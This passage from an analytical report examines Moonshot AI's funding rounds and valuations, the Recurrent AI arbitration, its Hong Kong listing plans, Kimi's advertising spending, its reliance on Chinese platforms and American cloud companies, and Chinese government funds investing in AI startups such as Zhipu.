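| Early 2026 (two rounds) | About $1.9 billion in total | Up to $10 billion | Unclear | Alibaba and others |
| May 2026 | About $2 billion | $20 billion | Post-money | Meituan, China Mobile, CPE |
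| July 2026 (Series F) | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | Probably post-money | Alibaba and others |
| October 2026 (Series G) | Undisclosed | About $50 billion | Probably pre-money | Undisclosed |

Xiaohongshu is a social media company, CPE is a private equity firm, and Wang Huiwen is a co-founder of Meituan.

Some reported valuations of Moonshot differ only because some include the new investment and others don't. Before the Series B, *Tencent, Alibaba Place Bets on Startups Racing to Become China's OpenAI* (Osawa and Liu) described talks at a pre-money valuation of $3 billion. Adding the $300 million investment gives the $3.3 billion that the research company Sacra reports, so TechNode (2024) was probably wrong to call $3 billion the post-money valuation. The May 2026 valuation of $20 billion in Bloomberg Law's *China's Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) already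 includes the roughly $2 billion that Moonshot raised.

The July round began at a pre-money valuation of $30 billion, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). Shortly before the round closed, Dina's *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (2026) put the figure at $31.5 billion. Adding the $3.5 billion that Moonshot eventually raised to this second figure gives $35 billion.

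Details of the early 2026 rounds are the least certain. The Standard's *China AI startup Moonshot AI hits US20 bln valuation* reports that three rounds in 2026, including the one in May, raised more than $3.9 billion, which leaves about $1.9 billion for the other two. Caproasia's *Moonshot AI* lists valuations of $4.8 billion and $10 billion for this period, but the $4.8 billion figure may be the Series C valuation plus the $500 million raised in that round.

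Dividing the amount raised by the post-money valuation shows how much of itself Moonshot sold each time:

February 2024: $1 billion ÷ $2.5 billion = 40%

August 2024: $0.3 billion ÷ $3.3 billion = 9%

May 2026: $2 billion ÷ $20 billion = 10%

July 2026: $3.5 billion ÷ $35 billion = 10%

Moonshot's existing owners therefore gave up four times as much of the company for its first billion dollars as for the $3.5 billion it raised in July 2026. The February 2024 percentage would be a little lower if part of the money bought existing shares.

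### What drove the valuation

Alibaba's investment explains part of the first jump, since the $2.5 billion valuation included $1 billion of new money. That valuation counts Alibaba's cloud credits at face value. Even without the new money, investors valued the existing business at $1.5 billion, about five times the 2023 figure. Moonshot had launched Kimi Chat in October 2023, and the chatbot could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once, more than any other commercial model at the time, according to TechNode.

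Kimi then became popular enough in March 2024 that "Kimi concept stocks", shares in listed companies that investors associated with the chatbot, trended on Chinese social media. Even so, the company's valuation in its August Series B, excluding the new money, was only about a fifth higher than before.

Moonshot's valuation then rose by less than a third in sixteen months. DeepSeek's R1 had shown that a strong model could attract users without a large marketing budget, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that R1's success led Moonshot to refocus on its underlying models. The arbitration may also have discouraged investors, but DeepSeek lowered expectations for other Chinese startups too, so it is hard to say how much the dispute mattered.

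Moonshot's valuation rose much faster in 2026, and its revenue grew too. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and other regular sales over a year, passed $100 million at the start of March and $200 million in April. The Standard attributes the growth to paying subscribers and to businesses using the Kimi K2.5 model through Moonshot's programming interface. Annual recurring revenue was $300 million by June.

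Investors paid roughly 100 times this revenue in each of three successive rounds:

early 2026: $10 billion ÷ $100 million = 100

May 2026: $20 billion ÷ $200 million = 100

June 2026 asking price: $30 billion ÷ $300 million = 100

The comparison is rough because the valuations are not all on the same basis and the date of the $10 billion round is uncertain. But it suggests that investors kept paying the same very high multiple of revenue as revenue grew, rather than becoming more optimistic about each dollar of it.

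The January listings of Zhipu and MiniMax may have helped persuade investors to accept that multiple. When Moonshot's valuation reached $20 billion in May, Zhipu was worth HK$424.6 billion (about $54 billion), more than seven times its value on its first day of trading, and MiniMax was worth HK$252.4 billion ($32 billion). An investor could expect a large profit if the stock market valued Moonshot similarly, although the high share prices might not last until it listed.

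Moonshot was already seeking a $30 billion valuation in early June, more than a month before it released Kimi K3, which is usually given as the reason for the July valuation. Jiang (2026), in *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China's AI race intensifies*, reports that HF Capital, the deal's financial adviser, described this target in a WeChat post and later removed the details. K3 seems to have had more effect on the size of the round. Moonshot had wanted $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

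The next increase, to $50 billion, had more to do with K3. One person told Bloomberg that daily sales had risen at least sixfold since the launch. If the June revenue had grown by the same factor, it would have reached about $1.8 billion a year, making $50 billion about 28 times revenue. This revenue estimate is generous because sales in the first two weeks after a launch may not last. As of September, Moonshot was aiming for annualized revenue of $2 billion by the end of 2026, Sacra reports.

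### The dispute over Recurrent AI

When Yang founded Moonshot in March 2023, he already had a startup, Recurrent AI, which he had co-founded in 2016. It sells AI tools for marketing and customer service. Zhang Yutao, another Recurrent co-founder, became Moonshot's chief technology officer. Zhang Yutong was a partner at the venture capital firm GSR Ventures who had invested in Recurrent and sat on its board.

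Investors in a startup commonly require its founders to work for it full-time, assign their inventions to it and not start a competing business. A founder who wants to leave for a new company may therefore need waivers of these terms from the investors. Recurrent's contracts are private, so their exact requirements are not known.

In November 2024, five of Recurrent's seven investors began arbitration against Yang and Zhang Yutao at the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre. TechNode names the claimants as GSR, Boyu Capital, Jingya Capital, Huashan Capital and Wanyu Capital. They alleged that the two founders had started Moonshot and raised money for it without obtaining the investors' waivers.

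*GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* (Sun, 2024) also lists Sequoia China (now HongShan) among the claimants. TechNode's list is more plausible because HongShan had invested in Moonshot and had little reason to challenge its founding.

Zhu Xiaohu, GSR's managing partner, gave the investors' side in a social media post in December, saying that Moonshot grew out of a project Recurrent had developed for more than two years and that the shareholders had not properly approved the spin-off. Recurrent's board did not sign a resolution on the spin-off until January 2024, about ten months after Moonshot's founding and a month before the Alibaba round.

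Zhu argued that even this resolution might be invalid because Zhang Yutong had a conflict of interest. He said she had concealed 9 million Moonshot shares, or 14% of the company, while Recurrent's investors together received 9.5%. He also said GSR dismissed her for this, and accused her of breaching her duties to investors in GSR's funds and to Recurrent's shareholders.

Yang replied that Zhang Yutong had received the shares for her long-term contribution as a co-founder of Moonshot. Zhang made no public statement at the time. Reports of her departure from GSR in April 2024 had attributed it to personal career plans, and Moonshot said then that she had not officially joined the company. By early 2026 she was representing Moonshot publicly as its president.

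The founders' lawyer said the case had no basis in law or fact, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration*. That statement does not explain whether the founders thought they had obtained the waivers or thought they did not need them.

A board can approve a spin-off on behalf of a company, but it normally cannot waive rights that individual investors hold under their own contracts. The founders might therefore have had a valid board resolution and still lacked some waivers. But they could argue that investors who accepted shares in Moonshot had agreed to the arrangement, and the investors could answer that they did not know about Zhang Yutong's stake when they accepted.

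In defending her shares, Yang explained why Moonshot might have wanted to reward her, but not whether she told GSR and Recurrent's other investors about them. Disclosure was especially important if she was working as a co-founder of Moonshot while still a GSR partner. Zhu is not a neutral witness either, since GSR had missed Moonshot's early rounds and stood to gain from a larger share of the company.

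### An offer to drop the claims

In the same December post, Zhu said he was willing to drop the claims against Yang and the founding team and direct his complaint at Zhang Yutong. This did not end the arbitration, because GSR was only one of the five claimants and Zhu could not withdraw the others' claims.

By late February 2025 both sides had paid the arbitration center and the tribunal was in place, according to TechNode (2025). Yang had offered to give up some of his shares, but fewer than the investors wanted. Zhang Yutong also faced a possible separate lawsuit over her duties to investors.

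No ruling or settlement has become public since, but the case may have ended privately, because arbitrations in Hong Kong are normally confidential. Moonshot's prospectus may show whether it has, since companies listing in Hong Kong have to disclose important legal claims.

One percent of Moonshot was worth about $33 million when the case began and about $500 million at the October 2026 valuation. If Yang gave the claimants some of his own shares, Alibaba's and Tencent's percentages would not change, but if Moonshot issued new shares to settle the dispute, all existing shareholders would be diluted.

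### Share sales in the Alibaba round

The Alibaba round also led to accusations that Moonshot's founders had cashed out too early. In April 2024, Chinese media reported that Yang had sold personal shares for tens of millions of dollars. Moonshot denied the reports and pointed to an employee incentive plan it had announced.

When an investor buys new shares, the money goes to the company, which can spend it on chips or researchers, but payment for existing shares goes to whoever sells them. Founders often sell a few shares in a large round, and a $50 million sale would have been only 5% of this round. But Moonshot was less than a year old and had little revenue, so critics could reasonably ask why its founder was taking money out.

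Alibaba's disclosure does not show whether such a sale took place. Alibaba's $800 million would have bought 32% of Moonshot at the round's $2.5 billion valuation, but it reported owning about 36%. It might have bought some existing shares at a discount or invested earlier at a lower price. Rounding in the published figures could also explain part of the difference.

Sun reports that two members of Alibaba's investment department who had worked on the deal left the company, and that some people inside Alibaba were unhappy about the affair. She does not establish that either employee did anything wrong or that the departures were connected to a sale by the founders.

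### Starting again with a platform's money

A founder who leaves one startup for another usually needs the goodwill of the first company's investors, because a small startup can't easily raise money while others might have a claim to the business. The Alibaba round weakened this pressure on Yang. Moonshot had more than $1 billion in cash and credits before the Recurrent investors filed their case, so it could keep training models during the arbitration.

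The same round gave the earlier investors more reason to object, because the value of a missing waiver depends on the value of the new company. TechNode reports that some of them complained only after Alibaba had invested and the valuation had risen. A larger share of Moonshot would not have been worth an arbitration if the company had failed, so their timing was not necessarily opportunistic.

Zhang Yutong's part in the Alibaba deal made the conflict more serious. She reportedly led the effort from Singapore to bring Alibaba in while she was still a partner at GSR. If Zhu's account of her shares is correct, the deal greatly increased the value of a stake that GSR did not know she held.

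Alibaba invested about a month after Recurrent's board signed its resolution. It may have considered that approval sufficient, or decided that the chance to buy a third of Moonshot was worth the legal risk. A platform like Alibaba could take that risk more easily than a small venture fund, because it could absorb the loss and expected to gain a cloud customer. There is no public evidence of what Alibaba's lawyers knew about the waivers.

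The dispute did not deter other investors for long. Tencent, which had invested before the arbitration, did so again in the Series C, a year after the case began. IDG led that round with $150 million, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*. These investments suggest that investors thought the claimants were unlikely to win control of Moonshot or stop it from operating, though the new investors may also have negotiated protection against losses from the case.

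### Plans to list in Hong Kong and Shanghai

At the end of 2025 Yang told employees that Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash and was in no hurry to list. But in July 2026 the company sent investors a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing. The listing could take place within half a year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

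Moonshot had raised billions of dollars in the meantime, so it was not about to run out of money, but a listing would let it raise more from the public to pay for models like K3.

In August, a person familiar with the fundraising denied reports that Moonshot would apply to list that month. Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO at the beginning of September, according to press reports that began with the Chinese outlet LatePost. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) notes that the company declined to comment. China Money Network reports that Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and the Chinese investment bank CICC are working on the offering.

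If Moonshot raises the planned $3 billion at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, it will sell about 5.7% of itself:

$3 billion ÷ ($50 billion + $3 billion) = 5.7%

That would be a smaller percentage than Zhipu or MiniMax sold in January, but more than five times the amount Zhipu raised. The final price could be quite different, and the October funding round may already have added to the $50 billion.

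A week after the filing, reports said Moonshot was also considering a Shanghai listing. Ruberry attributes the idea to Moonshot's need for cash and to the long line of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. Listing in Shanghai would give the company access to mainland investors, but a second listing would require a separate application and review. Nobody has reported such an application from Moonshot.

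In October, Moonshot's target for listing in Hong Kong moved to the first quarter of 2027. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reports that preliminary talks with investors could begin that month. The restructuring Moonshot needed before listing was taking longer than some earlier reports had suggested. In mid-November, the company was still closing its Cayman holding company and moving investors' stakes to the main Chinese company, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Sacra.

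American accusations are another risk for the offering. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips and of copying American models by training on their outputs. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Investors would want to know whether such claims could lead to sanctions or drive away foreign customers.

In early December 2026, Moonshot was still private and had not published a prospectus. A Hong Kong application normally lapses after six months, so Moonshot would probably have to renew its own if it had not listed by early March. The Shanghai listing was still only a possibility.

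## Advertising spending and access to users

Moonshot used some of the money it raised in 2024 to advertise Kimi. It had few other ways to reach a large audience quickly, because its biggest competitors owned the apps where people already spent their time.

### Why startups depend on their competitors

About 1.28 billion people in China used the mobile internet in June 2026, according to QuestMobile figures in 杨's *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's Douyin group each reached at least 98% of them. 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) reports that WeChat had 1.15 billion monthly users and Douyin 1.03 billion.

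A startup can advertise in these apps, but it then pays its competitors to find customers. AppGrowing, which tracks mobile ads in China, lists the advertising businesses of ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and the phone maker OPPO as partner platforms. App stores present a similar problem. Google's store does not operate in mainland China, so Android users mostly download apps from stores owned by phone makers or Tencent. The phone makers also have their own AI assistants, which they can preinstall.

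A platform can also refuse to sell the ads. Fu's *Subsidies Can't Buy Loyalty* cites industry insiders who said that Douyin at one point accepted almost no ads for other companies' AI apps while it promoted Doubao. ByteDance owned no shares in the tigers, so this does not show how it would have treated a startup it had invested in.

The platforms also own much of the material that chatbots look up. Fu found that Yuanbao drew on articles published in WeChat, Doubao on ByteDance's news service Toutiao, and Baidu's Ernie on the company's own publishing service. Kimi relied more on official information and outside media.

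### Kimi's advertising in 2024

In early 2024, Kimi attracted users mainly because it could read long documents. In March, Moonshot raised the limit from 200,000 Chinese characters to 2 million, but within a month Alibaba had announced a limit of 10 million for its own chatbot. Moonshot could not rely on a feature that larger companies copied so quickly, and it advertised heavily.

Many of the ads ran on Bilibili, a video site partly owned by Tencent and popular with students and young professionals. Fu reports that Zhipu and MiniMax struggled to match the prices Moonshot paid there. ByteDance then bought ads for Doubao that appeared when people searched Bilibili for "Kimi".

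Moonshot at first paid about 12 or 13 yuan (less than $2) for each new user. Fu dates this figure to early 2023, but Kimi did not launch until that October, so early 2024 is more likely. Later in 2024, Moonshot was paying at least 30 yuan (about $4) for each person who registered through Bilibili.

*Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (Zhang, 2025) puts Kimi's advertising spending in October 2024 at 199 million yuan ($27 million). Chinese AI apps spent more than 300 million yuan in total, apparently in the same month, so Kimi may have accounted for almost two-thirds of it. These figures are probably estimates based on the number of ads, and Moonshot may have paid less after discounts.

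A year of advertising at that rate would have cost about $330 million, slightly more than Moonshot had raised in its August funding round. If each registration cost 30 yuan, the October budget would have bought about 6.6 million of them:

199 million yuan ÷ 30 yuan = 6.6 million

Moonshot did not publish a retention rate, so it is unclear how many of these people kept using Kimi. According to figures Fu cites, about 4 million people visited its website in July 2024, an average of six times each. Kimi was free, though users could tip 5.2 to 399 yuan for priority at busy times. Users who paid nothing still cost Moonshot money for advertising and computing.

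Moonshot paused its large advertising campaigns in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. People familiar with the decision said excitement over DeepSeek was also bringing new users to Kimi, so Moonshot had less need for ads. This explanation suits Moonshot and is probably incomplete. R1's success had also made Moonshot's spending look wasteful, and Zhang notes that Moonshot had launched no new products in recent months. The other AI tigers, except StepFun, had also cut their advertising.

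Yang said around this time that Kimi had more than 36 million monthly users and that the company was concentrating on keeping them.

### What the platforms spent

The platforms continued to advertise. In April 2025, China Innovation Watch described ad spending for Doubao, Yuanbao and Quark, an Alibaba AI search app, as aggressive. There are no reliable totals for 2025, but some of the platforms' spending for the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026 is public.

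Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan ($437 million) promoting its Qwen app, partly by subsidizing bubble tea and other goods ordered through it, according to Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026). Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan in coupons through its Yuanbao app. ByteDance promoted Doubao through a partnership with the Spring Festival Gala, one of China's most-watched television programs, but Reuters does not report what ByteDance paid.

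The table shows how many people used each app before the holiday, at its peak and more recently. The February figures come from the data firm AICPB and the others from QuestMobile, so comparisons between them are approximate. Parameter reported the 2025 figures, and *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) gives the September 2026 figures.

| App | Daily users, early February 2026 | Daily users, holiday peak | Daily users, September 30, 2026 | Monthly users, September 2025 | Monthly users, September 2026 |
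|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | About 25 million | Over 100 million | 181 million | 172 million | 419 million |
| Yuanbao | 20 million | 50 million | No figure | About 33 million | No figure |
| Qwen | Under 10 million | 30 million | 29 million | No figure | 158 million |
| DeepSeek | No figure | No figure | No figure | 145 million | 123 million |

All three platforms' apps lost daily users after the holiday peak, and Yuanbao lost the most once its giveaway ended. Qwen kept 22 million on February 21, at least 12 million more than at the start of the month. Alibaba therefore spent up to 250 yuan for each additional daily user:

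3 billion yuan ÷ 12 million = 250 yuan

That is a lot compared with the 30 yuan Moonshot paid for each registration, although a daily user is worth more than someone who has only registered. Alibaba's spending also brought business to its shopping and delivery services, as people placed nearly 200 million orders through Qwen during the holiday. A startup offering the same discounts would have been paying to increase other companies' sales.

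By September, Qwen had more monthly users than DeepSeek, but they used it much less often. QuestMobile found that the average user opened Qwen fewer than 20 times that month, compared with 72 times for Doubao, about 65 for DeepSeek and 26 for Kimi. About 18% of Qwen's monthly users opened it on the last day of September, compared with 43% for Doubao. Alibaba's spending seems to have led many people to try Qwen, but not to use it every day.

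Doubao's growth is harder to attribute to a single campaign. It had 26 million monthly users in May 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported on its early lead, and its audience grew about sixteenfold by September 2026. ByteDance had both a popular product and the means to promote it, and it is unclear from the user numbers alone which mattered more.

### Placement inside the platforms' apps

A platform can also put a startup's model into an app that people already use, which could be more valuable than advertising. In September 2026, 639 million people used AI features inside other apps, compared with 546 million who used separate AI apps, according to QuestMobile figures that 杨 reports.

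The platforms have mostly given their own models the best placement in their apps. By the end of 2023, Alibaba had added Qwen to more than 20 products within DingTalk, its messaging and office app for businesses. In late 2024, ByteDance began testing ways to open Doubao from inside Douyin, according to Sacra's *Doubao Integrated Into Douyin Ecosystem*. WeChat's new assistant, Xiaowei, runs on a Tencent model.

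Alibaba's large stake in Moonshot probably did not bring Kimi much of this kind of access. Sacra's *Moonshot Dependency on Alibaba Ecosystem* claims that Kimi's consumer growth relies heavily on DingTalk and Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping app. But Sacra's *Embedding Kimi into Alibaba ecosystem* describes becoming part of Alibaba's products as the next phase of Moonshot's growth. Moonshot would also have had less reason to spend so much on Bilibili if Kimi had already been prominent in DingTalk or Taobao.

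Startups have found it easier to get into the platforms' cloud marketplaces, where businesses choose among models and pay for what they use, than into their consumer apps. A startup doesn't need the platform's investment to be listed. Alibaba's Bailian, for example, offers DeepSeek's models, although Alibaba owns no shares in DeepSeek. A cloud company earns money from the computing whichever model a customer chooses, but on a consumer app such as WeChat, a startup's chatbot would compete with the platform's own for users.

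Tencent's use of DeepSeek is the best available test of whether a stake makes a difference. In February 2025, Tencent added DeepSeek's R1 model to Yuanbao and began testing it in WeChat's search. It did not buy shares in DeepSeek until June 2026. It had already invested in five of the tigers, but there are no reports that it gave any of them a comparable place in these products. R1 was better than the Chinese alternatives and free to download, which evidently mattered more to Tencent than helping the companies it part-owned.

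The placement had limited value for DeepSeek. Because R1's weights were open, Tencent could run the model on its own computers and keep the users in Yuanbao, without necessarily paying DeepSeek. Some of the many users Yuanbao gained that month might otherwise have used DeepSeek's app, which was often overloaded in the first weeks after it became popular.

Xiaowei still ran on Tencent's own model after Tencent bought shares in DeepSeek, so the stake did not get DeepSeek into every Tencent product. DeepSeek is only one case, and an unusual one, because few models have been as far ahead of their domestic rivals as R1 was. A stake might still help a startup when several models are about equally good.

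Advertising on Xiaohongshu also suggests that a stake has limited effects. Zhang reports that the social media company invested in Moonshot in February 2024, but that a year later the leading AI advertisers on its app were Doubao and Ernie. Moonshot's shareholders could hardly expect Xiaohongshu to turn down ad revenue from Moonshot's competitors.

A platform can harm an outside company by blocking it or by declining to promote it. For years WeChat kept users from opening Taobao or Douyin links normally, until the government told internet companies in 2021 to stop blocking one another's links. No public evidence shows that Alibaba or Tencent has blocked a startup it part-owns. But both can decide which model appears first in their own apps, and a startup in which one of them holds a small stake has little power to object.

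### Selling to developers and foreign customers

After cutting its advertising, Moonshot came to rely more on developers, who pay to use its models in their own software, usually through a programming interface (API). Developers can find a model without seeing an ad on Douyin or opening WeChat. Moonshot had offered an API for businesses since August 2024, when the platforms were already cutting prices for similar services.

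Stronger models made this business much larger. After Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, demand for access exceeded its capacity. Some companies offered to commit to spending tens of millions of dollars, or to pay in advance, for priority access, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, Moonshot was paying to attract people who used Kimi for free.

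Moonshot also changed its mind about foreign customers. In 2024 it stopped work on two overseas apps, Ohai and Noisee, to concentrate on Kimi, and said they had only been experiments (Yicai Global, 2024). By the end of 2025, its overseas revenue had grown almost fourfold since the K2 Thinking model launched that November, and its paying subscribers had increased by 170%. These figures come from Yang's letter to employees, which did not give the revenue in dollars, so the growth may have started from a small base (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

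Other startups reduced their dependence on Tencent's and Alibaba's apps. MiniMax can reach its foreign consumers without them, though it still has to deal with Apple's and Google's app stores. Zhipu sells directly to companies and government bodies, which doesn't require a consumer app. StepFun reaches users through phone and car makers, but this makes it depend on those manufacturers.

Releasing a model's weights can also bring in customers without advertising. Developers anywhere can test the model, and cloud companies can offer it to their own clients. But other companies may earn most of the money, as Tencent could by offering DeepSeek's R1 in its Yuanbao app.

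Moonshot tried to limit this problem with the license for Kimi K3. Sacra reports that a company selling access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in revenue in any twelve months. The rule does not cover companies that use K3 internally or build it into a specific feature of another product. Large cloud companies would therefore normally need an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3, but an office app might include the model without one.

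A strong model can attract many users. When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, Kimi's monthly users rose by 62%, from about 26 million to 42 million, according to Xsignal data in *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026). Thirteen of the twenty largest AI apps lost users that month. At the 2024 price of 30 yuan per registration, 16 million new users would have cost Moonshot about 485 million yuan, though this comparison leaves out the cost of developing K3 and any ads Moonshot bought in July.

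Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted to use the new model, so on July 19 it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions and reserved its computing power for existing subscribers. It now depended less on the platforms for users, but it needed more chips, and it found the largest supply at Alibaba.

### Talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

American cloud companies could help with both problems, since they have many business customers and can run K3 on their own chips. In August 2026, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host the model, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed on how to divide the revenue, who could see customer data or how Moonshot could check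 the number of tokens customers used.

If a customer spent $100 on K3 through one of these clouds, Moonshot would receive at most $30, and the cloud company would provide the computing. On its own service, Moonshot would collect the full $100 but pay for the computing. A 30% share would therefore be more profitable for Moonshot than a direct sale if serving the customer directly cost it more than $70. Selling through the clouds would also let Moonshot sell to customers it had no capacity to serve.

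Few businesses could easily run K3 themselves, because such a large model needs a lot of hardware. Moonshot therefore needs cloud companies to reach many of these businesses, even though the weights are public. It had already signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese technology services company, announced one in July but did not say how the two companies would split the revenue.

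American politics made a larger agreement difficult. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on July 21 that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. A day later, the White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from copying and credited changes to the model's design. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes a further objection, that American companies would provide computing power, customers and revenue to a company their government was accusing of theft.

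Google, Microsoft and Amazon could promote rival models ahead of Moonshot's K3 on their clouds, just as Alibaba can promote Qwen. Google sells its own Gemini models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in American developers that compete with Moonshot. Moonshot would still be in a stronger position with several large distributors than with one, because it could send customers elsewhere if one treated it badly.

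The talks were still under way in September, and none of the companies had announced an agreement by early December. Microsoft already offers American cloud customers two of Moonshot's older open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and K2 Thinking, but its model catalog has no information on whether Moonshot receives any of the revenue.

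## Government funds and state companies as shareholders

The startups sold shares to the Chinese state as well as to the platforms. Six cities supplied almost half of the money that Zhipu raised before its listing, and after DeepSeek's second round, state investors together owned a little more of the company than Tencent did. The state holds these shares through separate investors, including telecom companies that could become the startups' customers and city governments that compete with one another for startups.

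### How a guidance fund works

A government guidance fund invests public money in industries that a national or local government wants to develop. The economist Lan Xiaohuan calls it American-style venture capital adapted to China and mixed with local government money, in The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*. A government agency sets a target size for the fund, provides part of the money and raises the rest from public and private investors, according to *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) reports that by 2021 China had more than 1,800 such funds, which hoped to raise a combined $1.52 trillion but may have had much less to invest.

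A guidance fund often leaves the choice of startups to the managers of a second fund. Beijing's municipal guidance fund, for example, supplied 99% of the capital for the city's AI industry fund, which invested in Zhipu. The AI fund's two managing partners put in 0.5% each. One belongs to the city and the other to Qiming Venture Partners, a private venture capital firm.

Governments want more than a profit from these funds. Teck Yong Heng, who used to work for a fund manager in Shenzhen, told AVCJ, a private equity publication, that their basic purpose is to support local growth, jobs, tax revenue and new industries. A city therefore usually requires the managers to invest a certain amount locally. If it puts 200 million yuan into a fund and sets the requirement at 1.5 times that amount, the managers have to direct 300 million yuan to local businesses. A startup from elsewhere can often qualify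 by opening a subsidiary in the city, which then hires people and pays taxes there.

Some state investors also want a guarantee that they can get their money back. Officials may have to answer for losses of public money, and Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025) says this strict supervision makes guidance funds cautious. These funds can ask for redemption rights, as private investors often do.

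The central government tried to weaken these habits in early 2025. Its new guidelines allow more investment across regions and more tolerance for losses, Chambers reports. But a city choosing among several startups can still prefer one that promises to open an office there.

Private fund managers accept such conditions partly because they have few other sources of yuan. One investor told ION Analytics that governments and guidance funds now supply most of the capital for yuan funds, and that private money is limited.

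### Four kinds of state investor

| Investor | Source of its money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National fund | Central government bodies and large state institutions | National AI industry fund, in DeepSeek |
| City or provincial fund | Local budgets and local state companies | Beijing's AI industry fund, in Zhipu |
| State-owned company | Its own business | China Mobile, in Moonshot and DeepSeek |
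| State bank, insurer or brokerage | Its own capital or its clients' money | Citic Securities, in DeepSeek |

The two categories overlap because state companies can own part of a government fund. The national AI industry fund, set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, got most of its capital from a national chip fund partly owned by China's largest state banks. The banks can therefore own a small part of DeepSeek through these funds without appearing on its list of investors.

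Public money can also reach a startup through a private manager. China's national pension reserve supplied 98% of the money in a fund that owned about 1.5% of Zhipu after its listing, but the venture capital firm Legend Capital manages that fund. The state is the main beneficiary of those shares but does not decide how to vote them.

### Zhipu's city shareholders

The table covers the main funds that local governments control or mostly finance. The figures come from the share numbers and prices in Zhipu's prospectus and leave out any shares the funds bought in the listing.

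| City | Amount invested | Share of Zhipu after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing (three funds) | 1.2 billion yuan | 4.8% |
| Tianjin | 950 million yuan | 3.6% |
| Shanghai | 500 million yuan | 1.9% |
| Zhuhai | 500 million yuan | 1.9% |
| Hangzhou (two funds) | 450 million yuan | 1.7% |
| Chengdu | 300 million yuan | 1.1% |
| Total | 3.9 billion yuan | 14.9% |

These cities supplied 47% of the 8.36 billion yuan that Zhipu raised before going public. They invested all but 200 million yuan of their money in the last funding series, between December 2024 and May 2025, and provided about 85% of the money Zhipu raised then. None of the platforms bought shares in that series.

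Later investors in Zhipu paid more for their shares. Meituan paid 300 million yuan in 2023 for shares that amounted to 3.9% of the company after its listing. Zhuhai's investment company paid 500 million yuan for a stake half that size. It first lent Zhipu the money, then converted the loans into shares in May 2025.

The size of these investments is easy to overstate. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) reported that two Shanghai state investors had put 1 billion yuan into Zhipu, but their joint fund paid only half of that before the listing. The rest may have been planned for later. DIGITIMES named two Hangzhou state investors in a 1 billion yuan round in March 2025, but they supplied less than half of it.

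In September 2024, Zhipu set up a company in Beijing with registered capital of 300 million yuan, and a fund from the city's Daxing district then invested the same amount in Zhipu. In October, Zhipu set up a company in Tianjin with registered capital of 950 million yuan, and the Tianjin fund invested the same amount in December. The matching amounts strongly suggest that Zhipu agreed in return to put the money back into the places it came from. Zhipu lists no principal subsidiary in the other four cities, though it may have smaller offices there.

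The investors also had redemption rights. Zhipu suspended these just before it first applied to list at the end of June 2025, but the rights would have returned if it had failed to list within twelve months. By December 2025 Zhipu had spent 58% of the money it had raised, leaving about 3.5 billion yuan. That was less than the six cities alone had invested, so a failed listing could have put the company in serious trouble.

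The cities have made a large paper profit. At Zhipu's market value of $66 billion in early September 2026, their 14.9% stake was worth almost $10 billion, around eighteen times what they had paid, though later share issues may have reduced their percentage a little. Chinese law bars them from selling until January 2027, a year after the listing.

The city of Beijing also put state capital into Zhipu's listing as one of the cornerstone investors, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), published by the city government, says the listing puts Beijing at the forefront of the global race in large models.

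### Shanghai's startups and China Mobile

Shanghai has invested in two AI tigers based there, StepFun and MiniMax. City funds were the main investors in StepFun's Series B. According to press reports, several Shanghai state investors also joined its next round, in January 2026, alongside the investment arm of China Life, a state insurer. StepFun has not published a prospectus, so the size of the city's stake is not public.

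Shanghai's main state investment company reportedly joined MiniMax's August 2025 funding round. MiniMax sold only about 9.2% of its equity in that round, so the stake the city bought must have been well below Alibaba's.

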